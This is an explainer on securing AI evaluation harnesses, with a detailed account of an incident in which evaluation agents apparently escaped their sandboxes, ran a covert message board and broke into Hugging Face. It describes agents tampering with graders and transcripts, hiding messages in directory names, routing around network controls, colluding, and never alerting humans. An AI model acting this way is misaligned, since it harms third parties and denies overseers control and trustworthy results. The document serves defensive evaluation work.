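# Securing AI evaluation harnesses against the systems they measure

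## What an evaluation harness is and why an agent can interfere with it

An evaluation harness is the software and infrastructure that tests an AI agent. It delivers a task, gives the agent an environment to work in, grades what the agent produces and records the result. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI developer Anthropic distinguishes this from the "agent harness", the program that lets a model call tools and act. A test scores the model and that program together, so "agent" here means both together.

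Laboratories weigh evaluation scores when they decide whether to release a model. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agent benchmarks as a guide to investment and deployment as well. Governments also run their own evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier systems since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. Buyers use scores to choose between models, and researchers use them to track progress and decide what to work on next.

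### One task from start to score

DeepSWE is a benchmark of long engineering jobs in software repositories. In one of its tasks, the agent must extend the interpreter for ABS, a small scripting language, so that a program can take every second character of a string, turning "abcdef" into "ace". *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) follows this task through all the parts of a harness.

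The harness starts from a directory of task files. DeepSWE uses the format of Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks. Harbor's *Overview* lists the directory's contents as an instruction, a configuration file, a specification of the environment, a solution and the tests. The agent should see the instruction and the ABS repository, but not the value "ace" in the tests. A task's *hidden data* is the information the agent should not see, such as expected answers, unreleased tests and random seeds.

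The harness uses the specification to build a *sandbox*, a confined computer environment in which the agent's commands run. The sandbox is usually a container, which isolates a group of programs but shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on. The model typically runs on its provider's servers, and a model connection links it to the harness. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, the model replies with a command, and the harness runs the command in the sandbox and sends back the output. According to AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation, the main evaluation process in Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, handles these tool calls, while the shell commands they trigger run in the sandbox. The harness records the messages, reasoning and tool calls in a *transcript*.

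When the agent stops, the *grader* decides whether the attempt passes. For the ABS task, the grader applies the agent's changes in a second environment, builds the modified interpreter, runs it on expressions from the tests and compares the results with the expected ones. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, instead runs its tests in the same container the agent worked in. The verdict then goes to a score store. In Harbor, the test script writes a numerical reward to a file inside the environment where the tests run.

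The agent has legitimate business with most of these parts, and trouble starts where its reach goes further than the task needs.

| Part | What the agent properly does with it | What it may also reach in a weak harness |
|---|---|---|
| Task files | Reads the instruction and the repository | Reference solutions, expected values, a fix in the repository's history |
| Sandbox | Edits files, installs software, starts processes | The host machine, if the configuration grants too much |
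| Model connection | Sends its requests to the model | The provider's file storage and web search, which run outside the sandbox |
| Grader | Supplies the work for inspection | The tests, the tools they call, the report of their outcome |
| Score store | Nothing | The reported result, if the agent's code runs beside it |
| Transcript | Produces much of its content | The judgement of a reviewer, whom its text can mislead |

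A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes from something the agent can influence to something the score relies on. A bank counter is a similar boundary, where the teller counts a customer's notes before crediting the account rather than relying on the amount written on the deposit slip. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, in effect relied on the slip alone. Wang and colleagues showed that its evaluator accepted a test report from a container that the submitted patch could alter, and that one nine-line file in the patch was enough to mark every test as passed.

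The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the score to be sound. A shopper who buys cheese by weight relies on the scale and the inspector who certified it, but doesn't need to trust the shopkeeper. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that monitors evaluations for reward hacking, lists its trusted parts as the evaluation host, the host's operating system and container software, and BenchShield's own reusable components. The list excludes the agent, its workspace and any task code outside the grading boundary. Many harnesses have no such list, and their operators may be relying on parts they have never examined.

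### Why an agent is harder to grade than an answer sheet

A conventional AI benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. The model replies, a script compares the reply with the key, and the model cannot change the script or the key. An agent works in a loop, and its early actions can change something that the grader reads later. Zheng and colleagues conclude that even a correct scoring function can produce a misleading result, because the agent may have influenced its inputs. A reviewer therefore has to check the grader's code and also know where each of its inputs came from.

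The problem is worse when the grader has to run the agent's code. A grader can check some work by reading it. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks for the winning moves in a chess position, and a script can compare the agent's text file with the right moves. In the ABS task, however, the only practical way to learn what the modified interpreter does with "abcdef" is to run it. The agent has stopped by then, but Houlamy and colleagues point out that its running code can report false results, rewrite nearby tests or interfere with whatever gathers its output.

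In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what happens when an agent can edit the script that scores its work. The prompt told agents to improve a machine-learning model's metric and did not mention tampering. In half of the runs, the agent changed the evaluation code or tried to. The experiment used small, older models and pooled two agent designs, so this figure is a poor predictor of how often any current system would tamper. The method for detecting tampering transfers better to current systems. Atinafu and Cohen computed each metric twice, once with the agent's copy of the script and once with a clean copy the agent could not access, and compared the results to identify inflated scores. Scoring with only the clean copy eliminated successful tampering but increased the median running time by about 25–31%.

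Code under test can also crash or hang, so the harness needs a rule for checks that never finish. A harness *fails closed* if it refuses, or counts as a failure, whatever the check could not clear, and *fails open* if it lets it through. Houlamy and colleagues found a grader that failed open while comparing verdicts on DeepSWE. On one task, the benchmark's own grader counted crashed tests as passed five times, and the agent did not need to cheat for this to happen. In their own framework, a crash or timeout in the agent's code fails the test, while a fault in the harness's infrastructure makes the attempt invalid, so it gets no verdict and never counts as a pass.

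### False scores and breaches

This can lead to two kinds of failure. In a *false score*, the recorded result does not reflect whether the agent did the task. In a *breach*, the agent acts outside the test, on the machine that hosts the test, on the evaluator's other systems or on systems belonging to third parties.

*Reward hacking*, raising the measured score without doing the intended task, is the cause of false scores that matters most for security. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that roughly a quarter of its correct answers were reference patches copied from the repositories' commit history. Reward hacking cannot be detected from the score alone. Zheng and colleagues describe two runs of a record-matching task that earned the same reward. One agent had built a working pipeline from the data provided, while the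 other had downloaded the hidden labels from a public repository and submitted answers derived from them.

Scores can also be too low. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

Estimates of how often agents cheat differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for runs that succeeded by cheating. They found 0.3% on Cybench, a set of security challenges, 0.1% and 0.2% for two kinds of cheating on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on an internal security benchmark, all of them lower bounds. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts, successful or not, including attacks on systems that were not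 the target. By that count, every model tested cheated some of the time. An evaluator worried about a published score needs the rate of successful cheating, while one worried about the safety of its network needs the rate of attempts.

AISI has also documented breaches. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system that was running a cyber evaluation. After an investigation, AISI's *Incident Report* stated that agents had acted against real people and organisations 19 times, across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents could do all this without escaping their sandboxes.

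Measures that prevent false scores do little to prevent breaches, and vice versa. Evaluators guard against false scores by keeping the answers and the verdict where the agent's code cannot access them, and against breaches by restricting the network and monitoring runs as they happen. Houlamy and colleagues argue that a stronger sandbox would not stop the known attacks on grading, because those attacks use access that the benchmark grants. Similarly, a flawless grader would not have helped the open-source maintainer.

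But either failure can lead to the other. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented benchmark to show how a breach can produce a false score. The agent is supposed to find flaws in programs, but it escapes its container, reads the answers on the host and gets everything right without analysing any of the programs. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI began with a similar search, when agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while looking for material related to their tasks.

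An agent trying to pass an evaluation can also cause a security breach that earns it no score. In one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, though AISI accepts that it could have succeeded against a less secure design. The other case also involved faulty tasks. In some of the 122 runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, since some agents did the same with correct instructions. Still, unsolvable tasks seem to be a security risk as well as a wasted measurement, so checking that tasks are solvable is part of security work.

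### The precedent of programming contests

Organisers of programming contests were grading code from people with a motive to cheat long before AI agents existed. In *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006), Forišek explained that a typical contest system compiles the contestant's program, runs it in a sandbox on prepared inputs and checks the output. He urged designers to treat such a system as a secure IT system and listed the attacks it would face, many of which contestants had already tried. One submission printed no answers and instead planted a fake version of the tool that compared outputs. The judging software then ran the fake, which reported no differences and deleted itself.

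The same weakness has appeared in agent benchmarks. In a Terminal-Bench case that Houlamy and colleagues cite, an agent replaced a download utility that the test setup later called, and the tests reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. In both cases, the grader relied on a tool that the party being tested could replace. Forišek's advice still applies. He recommended making the design public and, ideally, keeping most of the restricted material off the machine that runs the submission.

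In a programming contest, a contestant submits one program, which the system compiles and runs under preset limits, whereas an agent leaves a modified environment with edited source files, newly installed packages, altered tools, and perhaps a server still running. The grader needs a rule for how much of this counts as the answer. SplitBench, the framework that Houlamy and colleagues built, carries over only changed files from the directories meant to hold the agent's work, which makes grading more like grading a contest entry. However, this method can't carry over a running process, which three of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks require.

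## How OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation failed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents working in parallel. The agents got their software from a shared internal server, which they also used to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

No other failure of an evaluation harness has such a full public record. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published their own investigation. Both accounts describe controls that failed one after another, and OpenAI traces the first failures to training runs two months before the break-in.

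### The intended design

ExploitGym's 898 tasks test whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task names a vulnerability in a target program, which runs in a separate container from the agent. To pass, the agent must exploit that vulnerability and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in.

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the network separately. The containers had no direct internet access, so agents requested software packages from a *package mirror*, an internal server that supplies packages to sandboxes. The mirror had its own internet access so that it could download packages. It ran Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Some research workloads could also read web pages through a cache with centrally enforced rules.

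OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists other missing protections, including the production system prompts and a model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. That left the sandbox, the network boundary and the security team's general monitoring to contain agents whose task was to break into software.

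*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was also publicly available. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents.

### Warning signs from May to July

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make the mirror fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it and left a note on the mirror asking for it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. They could exchange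 notes without exploiting a security flaw because the shared credential let each agent write where the others could read.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make the mirror send requests to outside addresses, and they shared the method through the notes. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes as a message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

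A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a different flaw, in how the mirror renewed access tokens, and gained administrator rights on the mirror. They created accounts for themselves and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan for open network ports. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the mirror both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

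This looks like the best chance OpenAI missed. The alert had worked, and the responders had identified the right evaluation and server. Judging by the changes OpenAI later announced, it lacked a clear rule for when such a finding must halt a run and who decides.

The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the mirror and it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found the unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. Over two days OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes, restricted the requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. A rebuilt mirror without the old messages came online on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed the next day. By then two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know of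 it or understand what it meant.

The repair dealt with a compromised server, but separate runs still shared a machine with a path to the internet, which was what had made the server useful to the agents. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online, agents reached the public internet again. Later that day they restarted the message board by creating directories on the mirror and putting the messages in the directory names. According to OpenAI, they could do this without logging in, so removing the shared credential did not stop them.

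Wiping the server also did not change what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when the first message board and the internet route existed. It later found rare cases in training where agents had earned reward for working together through improvised channels, which probably made the same idea more obvious to them in July.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

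On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their containers. When the second agent tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited the mirror, which was exempt from those controls, and reached the internet through it.

On the same day, agents took over a test application for a related benchmark called CyberGym. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running the application, which did not require a login. It gave the agents a more convenient base on the internet than the mirror. The agents did not breach Modal's own platform. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the site, and posted the credentials on the message board.

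Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return its internal files, including credentials. By that afternoon an agent was running commands on a production server. In under 13 hours, agents went from running code in one process to having administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network and its messaging platform. Hugging Face cut off their access that day.

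Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the intrusion. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

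### Inside OpenAI's own systems

The alert on 19 July came from a series of actions against OpenAI's research infrastructure that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Some of those actions targeted the evaluation itself.

In the first of these, on 9 July, an agent tricked the mirror into storing an image the agent had supplied under the name of a trusted benchmark container image. If the harness had then created or restarted the target program, it could have run the agent's version, and the agent could have passed its task by attacking a target it already controlled. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload ran the false image. When a harness fetches its targets from a server that agents can influence, its trusted computing base has to include that server, and agents had already compromised this one once.

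On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from a container on the mirror's cluster and take control of the machine it ran on. In a separate run, agents based on another internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror anyone could read. They used these to make themselves administrators again. Agents went on to control the cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

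In the ExploitGym environment, an agent took over the live container for its challenge and replaced the software listening for connections. This gave agents control of endpoints that other agents used to reach the challenge, so no result that passed through those endpoints could be trusted.

The first alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than a week late, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, escaped to the host machine and seized the challenge endpoints. The alert did not limit the damage that day, because nobody could stop the evaluation quickly.

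### The outside investigation

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators worked from two main sources, a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. Getting a complete set of transcripts took all three visits. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this set by picking random messages from the board and checking whether the set included the agents that wrote them. It held only a minority of the relevant activity, roughly 30% according to OpenAI's own repeat of the test.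 For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had touched the board. The investigators could then connect 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the combined set.

The early selection would have given a distorted picture, and only the sampling test showed how incomplete it was. Many transcripts still lacked short stretches of activity, and the investigators estimated that they had covered a bit over 90% of the board's traffic. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, after agents gained control of the cluster that ran the mirror. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents deleted or edited messages on the board, but they could not rule it out.

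OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Almost all of the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. It removed some figures and allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

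A more serious weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much for three people to read, so the investigators delegated the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that the agents had deliberately deceived them. The figure of 700 attackers comes from this kind of automated classification, so it is better read as an estimate. The main events are more certain, since OpenAI's technical records show the same intrusion.

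### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks have no solution because the target cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability, and this is not always easy to determine in advance. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task may still be solvable, but the gap suggests that being stuck was a large part of why agents looked for other routes.

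The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841. It had worked out that the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag, because the program it was attacking discarded the flaw's output. It had already noticed other agents' activity on the mirror, and it posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in. It had given some agents far larger budgets than its public products offer, to measure their maximum ability.

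The agents discovered that they could calculate the flag for any task from public information about the benchmark, and one of them confirmed this against a real flag. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation under the same title, writes that they had this universal cheat within four hours. A correct flag was all they needed to pass, but most kept working because they believed it was not enough.

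The ExploitGym paper, which the software developer Simon Willison dates to 11 May 2026, and the benchmark's code were public. Agents that had reached the internet read there that grading required both a correct flag and proof that the agent had obtained it through the intended vulnerability. They inferred that a model judge would read their transcripts to check for that proof. Their instructions also told them that any approach other than using the intended vulnerability would fail. But OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag.

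So the agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Some built easier versions of their target programs and tried to get the harness to load them. Others left scripts running so that, after they submitted, the scripts would report to the board how the grader worked. Some tampered with their own transcripts. Agents with little budget left sometimes gave up their chance of passing to run experiments for the others. The agents began searching for Hugging Face credentials as part of this effort, hoping that records of other evaluation runs would show how the grader worked.

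The weak grader was a separate problem, since an agent that only submitted a calculated flag would have passed. Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so the number of false scores is unknown. Adding the missing check would have made the scores more reliable, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because the agents already behaved as if the check were there.

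OpenAI and the investigators differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". In August it still called the search for answers online a primary driver, but it also described the agents' preoccupation with the grader. Wijk and colleagues emphasize the grader more. They had an analysis agent classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking the grader's code or information about the grader, and roughly 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The two goals overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classification carefully. If it is roughly right, better protection for the answers would have removed only part of the incentive to attack.

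Training may have strengthened these habits. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the hidden original into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model.

The agents' own judgement was the last thing that could have stopped them. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took the post as permission. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents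 that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

### The controls and what OpenAI has changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and restricted access to the internal model. It argues that its existing protections would have helped. In an evaluation built after the incident, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. This is promising, but an evaluator would also need to know how much the same prompt lowers measured ability, since the test was meant to measure maximum ability.

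OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight. An alert would have helped only if staff had responded better than they did on 27 June, when they had the information and let the run continue.

The last column of the table gives the changes OpenAI had announced by 26 August 2026. Some were still in progress at that date.

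| Control | What it was meant to do | Why it did not hold | What OpenAI says it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A container for each run | Keep agents away from the host machine and from each other | Agents took control of the surrounding virtual machine, and the shared mirror connected separate runs | High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network isolation at the sandbox and the cluster |
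| No direct internet access | Keep agents away from outside systems | Agents made the mirror send requests for them | High-risk workloads may have neither direct nor indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific needs |
| Package mirror | Supply software without contact with public registries | It had unknown flaws, its own internet access and space where agents could leave messages | OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services |
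| Outbound network rules | Refuse connections to forbidden destinations | They blocked an agent on 9 July, which then went through the mirror | Independent firewalls enforce the limits, and workloads should be unable to alter their own network boundary |
| Security alerts | Reveal attacks on the research environment | Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, and the next decisive alert came after the Hugging Face intrusion | More sensors and tripwires, and tools in development to halt an evaluation across the company |
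| Monitoring of written reasoning | Detect cheating and attempts to get around safeguards | OpenAI did not run it on these evaluations | Mandatory for tool-using training and evaluations at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol; staff must pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
| Incident response | Contain a compromise before work resumes | Leaders did not know about the message board, and evaluations restarted two days after the mirror went offline | Clearer rules on when to escalate, who can stop a run and who approves a restart |
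| Production safeguards | Block dangerous requests and keep models within bounds | OpenAI left them off to measure full ability | Models return to use case by case, with conditions on prompts, network access, monitoring and review |
| Instructions to use only the named vulnerability | Keep agents on the intended task | Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways around the rule and accepted directions from other agents | Training that rewards stopping safely on broken tasks and teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions |

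## Writing the threat model

A *threat model* is a written account of what an evaluation must protect, what the agent may do and which components the operator trusts. Writing one while the design can still change shows the operator which attacks nobody has planned for. For example, OpenAI says it designed the network controls for its research environment to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. It does not mention agents passing notes through the package mirror or attacking the mirror itself.

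### The procedure

The operator begins by listing what an attack could damage: the verdict, the hidden data, the records of each run, and any credentials or outside systems the agent could reach. An operator who thinks only about false scores will probably leave out the credentials and outside systems.

The next part of the threat model covers the channels, meaning everything the agent can influence. Reviewers can find most of them in two passes through the harness. The first pass works backwards from the verdict, and Wang and colleagues advise reviewers to ask of each input the grader reads, "what if the agent controlled this?" The second works forwards from the agent. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers training models by reinforcement learning, works this way and assumes that the model will use any capability its environment exposes. In that environment, the model can rewrite almost any file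 in the sandbox, including system libraries and the program through which the platform runs its commands. The backward pass alone would have missed ExploitGym's message board, because no grader read it.

The operator then writes down what the agent knows about the grading, whether it can get help from other runs, and what its code can still do after the agent stops. These assumptions determine much of the cost of the harness.

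The last part of the threat model is the trusted computing base, with a reason for each entry. The trusted components in *Avalon-M1* are the server that manages its environments, outside services such as the egress proxy (a gateway that all outgoing traffic must cross), and gVisor, a substitute kernel that stands between sandboxed programs and the host's own. Houlamy and colleagues trust the container software, the benchmark's authors and their own framework. They still count some faults in trusted components as failures of their design, such as a parser crash caused by a malformed file or an escape through a badly configured container. They also list what their scores do not cover: escapes through bugs in the container software itself, leaks through hardware timing, misuse of services the agent may legitimately reach, and weak acceptance tests.

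*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators of hacking ability should specify their containment assumptions. It treats network access, privileges, monitoring, stop conditions and responsibility for responding to incidents as part of an evaluation's security claim. Two laboratories that report the same score have not measured the same thing if they tested under very different restrictions.

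### Checking the lists against known flaws

Past failures are a useful check on a list of threats written from scratch. Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. They use these classes to guide BenchJack, their automated auditor.

| Flaw class | Part of the harness | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Sandbox and grader, when they share an environment | Grade outside the agent's environment, on a copy of its work |
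| Answers shipped with the test | Task files, and any public copy within reach | Remove answers and grading criteria from everything the agent can read |
| Remote code execution into the evaluator | Grader's handling of input | Treat submissions strictly as data and reject any that do not fit the expected format |
| Prompt injection of the model judge | Model judge | Mark off the agent's text from the judge's instructions, and check the judge's scores against fixed rules |
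| Weak string matching | Grader's comparison with the expected answer | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers, and test the grader on wrong ones |
| Evaluation logic gaps | Grader's rules for giving credit | Check the content of every answer, and confirm that an empty one scores zero |
| Trusting untrusted output | Path from the test environment to the score store | Recompute or verify results that the agent's code could have written |
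| Excessive permissions | Sandbox and network | Grant only the access that each task needs |

Some of these failures look alike but need different fixes. Moving the grader to another machine fixes an isolation failure, but it does not help if the grader then executes part of the submission as code.

Flaws can also be more dangerous in combination. Wang and colleagues found that in the AgentBench benchmark, the grader for database tasks could execute an agent's answer as code. The grader's container could also control the host's container software, a permission the tasks did not require. The unsafe grader alone let an agent forge scores, but with the extra permission, an agent could take over the host.

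The classes come from cases of reward hacking, so they cover false scores better than breaches. None directly covers separate runs that help each other.

### What an isolated grader still lets through

Zheng and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and set seven conditions that a sound run must meet. The conditions follow a run from setup to the release of its results:

- **Observation integrity:** the agent does not see protected information.
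- **Authority integrity:** the agent does not control anything that belongs to the grader.
- **Handoff integrity:** the agent's work reaches the grader only as declared files or data.
- **Reward provenance:** the score comes from the trusted grader's output.
- **Failure handling:** a crash, timeout, skipped test or unreadable result never counts as a pass.
- **Release and reset integrity:** logs, feedback and leftover files do not carry protected information to the agent or affect a later run.
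- **Semantic adequacy:** the evidence that the grader accepts means what the benchmark intends.

The condition on release and reset covers some of what the eight classes miss, such as a note that one run leaves on a shared server for another. But the biggest additions are failure handling and semantic adequacy. Zheng and colleagues compared six common isolation measures, including a separate environment for the grader, and none reduced either problem, because both depend on how the grader interprets what it receives.

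Wang and colleagues found that the grader in MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions, could fail open. When its scoring function hit an error, the harness recorded a missing score, which later stages did not treat as a failure. Reporting every fault as an error is no safer. *Avalon-M1* describes a grader that reports an error whenever the restricted environment for submitted code fails, so an agent could disable that environment and turn every grade into an error.

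*RecreationWorld* (2026) asks agents to rebuild programs they can use but whose source they cannot see. A failed isolation check invalidates the run without lowering the model's score. This is sound as long as the agent cannot cause the failure. An agent that could cause it might void its bad runs and keep its good ones. The operator therefore has to decide, for each kind of failure, whether the agent could have caused it, and count it against the agent if so.

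Semantic adequacy is harder to secure. Lean is a language for computer-checked proofs, with a small core program that verifies each one. In a Lean task from Terminal-Bench 3, an agent sent only the files it was supposed to submit across the boundary, but those files switched off this verification and contained an invalid proof. The isolated grader rebuilt the project faithfully and gave it full marks.

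Weak tests can cause the same problem without any tampering. One Terminal-Bench task requires counting the tokens in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. Houlamy and colleagues report an attempt that passed with a file containing every number below ten million.

Zheng and colleagues rely on a reviewer, rather than their formal rules, to check semantic adequacy. They attach a question to the task for the reviewer to answer. For the record-matching task in which one agent downloaded the hidden labels, the question is whether the agent worked out the matches from the records or copied them.

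### How much to assume about the agent

Many benchmarks are safe only if the agent has not read the grading code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by having Claude Opus 5 attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with and without the grader's source code.

| State of the tasks | Successful attacks without the source | Successful attacks with the source |
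|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Grader moved to its own sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After repeated automated repair | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader more than halved the success rate of an agent that had to guess, but barely hindered one that could read the code. An operator who tested only with uninformed agents would greatly overestimate how well the repair worked.

Assuming that the agent does not know the grading code saves a lot of repair work, and may be reasonable for a private benchmark used once. But the assumption fails once the code appears in the agent's training data or on a site the agent can reach, and the operator cannot tell from the score when that happens. An operator who relies on secrecy therefore needs to protect the grading code like the rest of the hidden data.

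Houlamy and colleagues assume the agent knows everything about the grading except the hidden data and random seed. In their tests of SplitBench, full knowledge raised the success rate among completed attacks from 16% to 25%, a much smaller difference than Zeng and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the attacking model's safeguards stopped more of the attempts made with less knowledge.

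In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) defend against an agent that cannot see the grader, but they search for flaws with one that can. They reason that a repair removes a flaw however the attacker found it. On one task about writing fast code for graphics processors, attackers that could see the grader twice found a way to inflate the measured speed, which all 49 attempts without that access missed. This is an efficient way to strengthen a test, but it does not show that the test would hold up if its grader were published.

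Operators also have to decide whether the threat model should assume that separate runs can cooperate. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, but Wijk and colleagues understood that the mirror's software was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. Agents could see traces of each other's package downloads before they exchanged any messages.

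An operator who assumes that runs are independent may share caches, servers and accounts among them, and rate each weakness by what one agent could do with it. If the runs are not independent, one agent's discovery can help all the others, and several minor weaknesses can add up to a serious attack. Repeated attempts at a task also stop being independent measurements, as happened when agents with identical tasks formed teams on the ExploitGym board.

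Cooperation also lets runs pool their budgets. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest treating an environment as effectively secure if an agent trying to cheat has not compromised it after spending, say, $10,000. An evaluation with 1,000 cooperating runs at $20 each has twice that budget.

The agent's code may still run after the agent stops. An operator can safely ignore this if the grader only reads a text file. In other cases, an operator who assumes the code stops with the agent can run tests in the container where the agent worked. This is simple and lets the tests examine a live server, but the results then come from an environment the agent may have tampered with.

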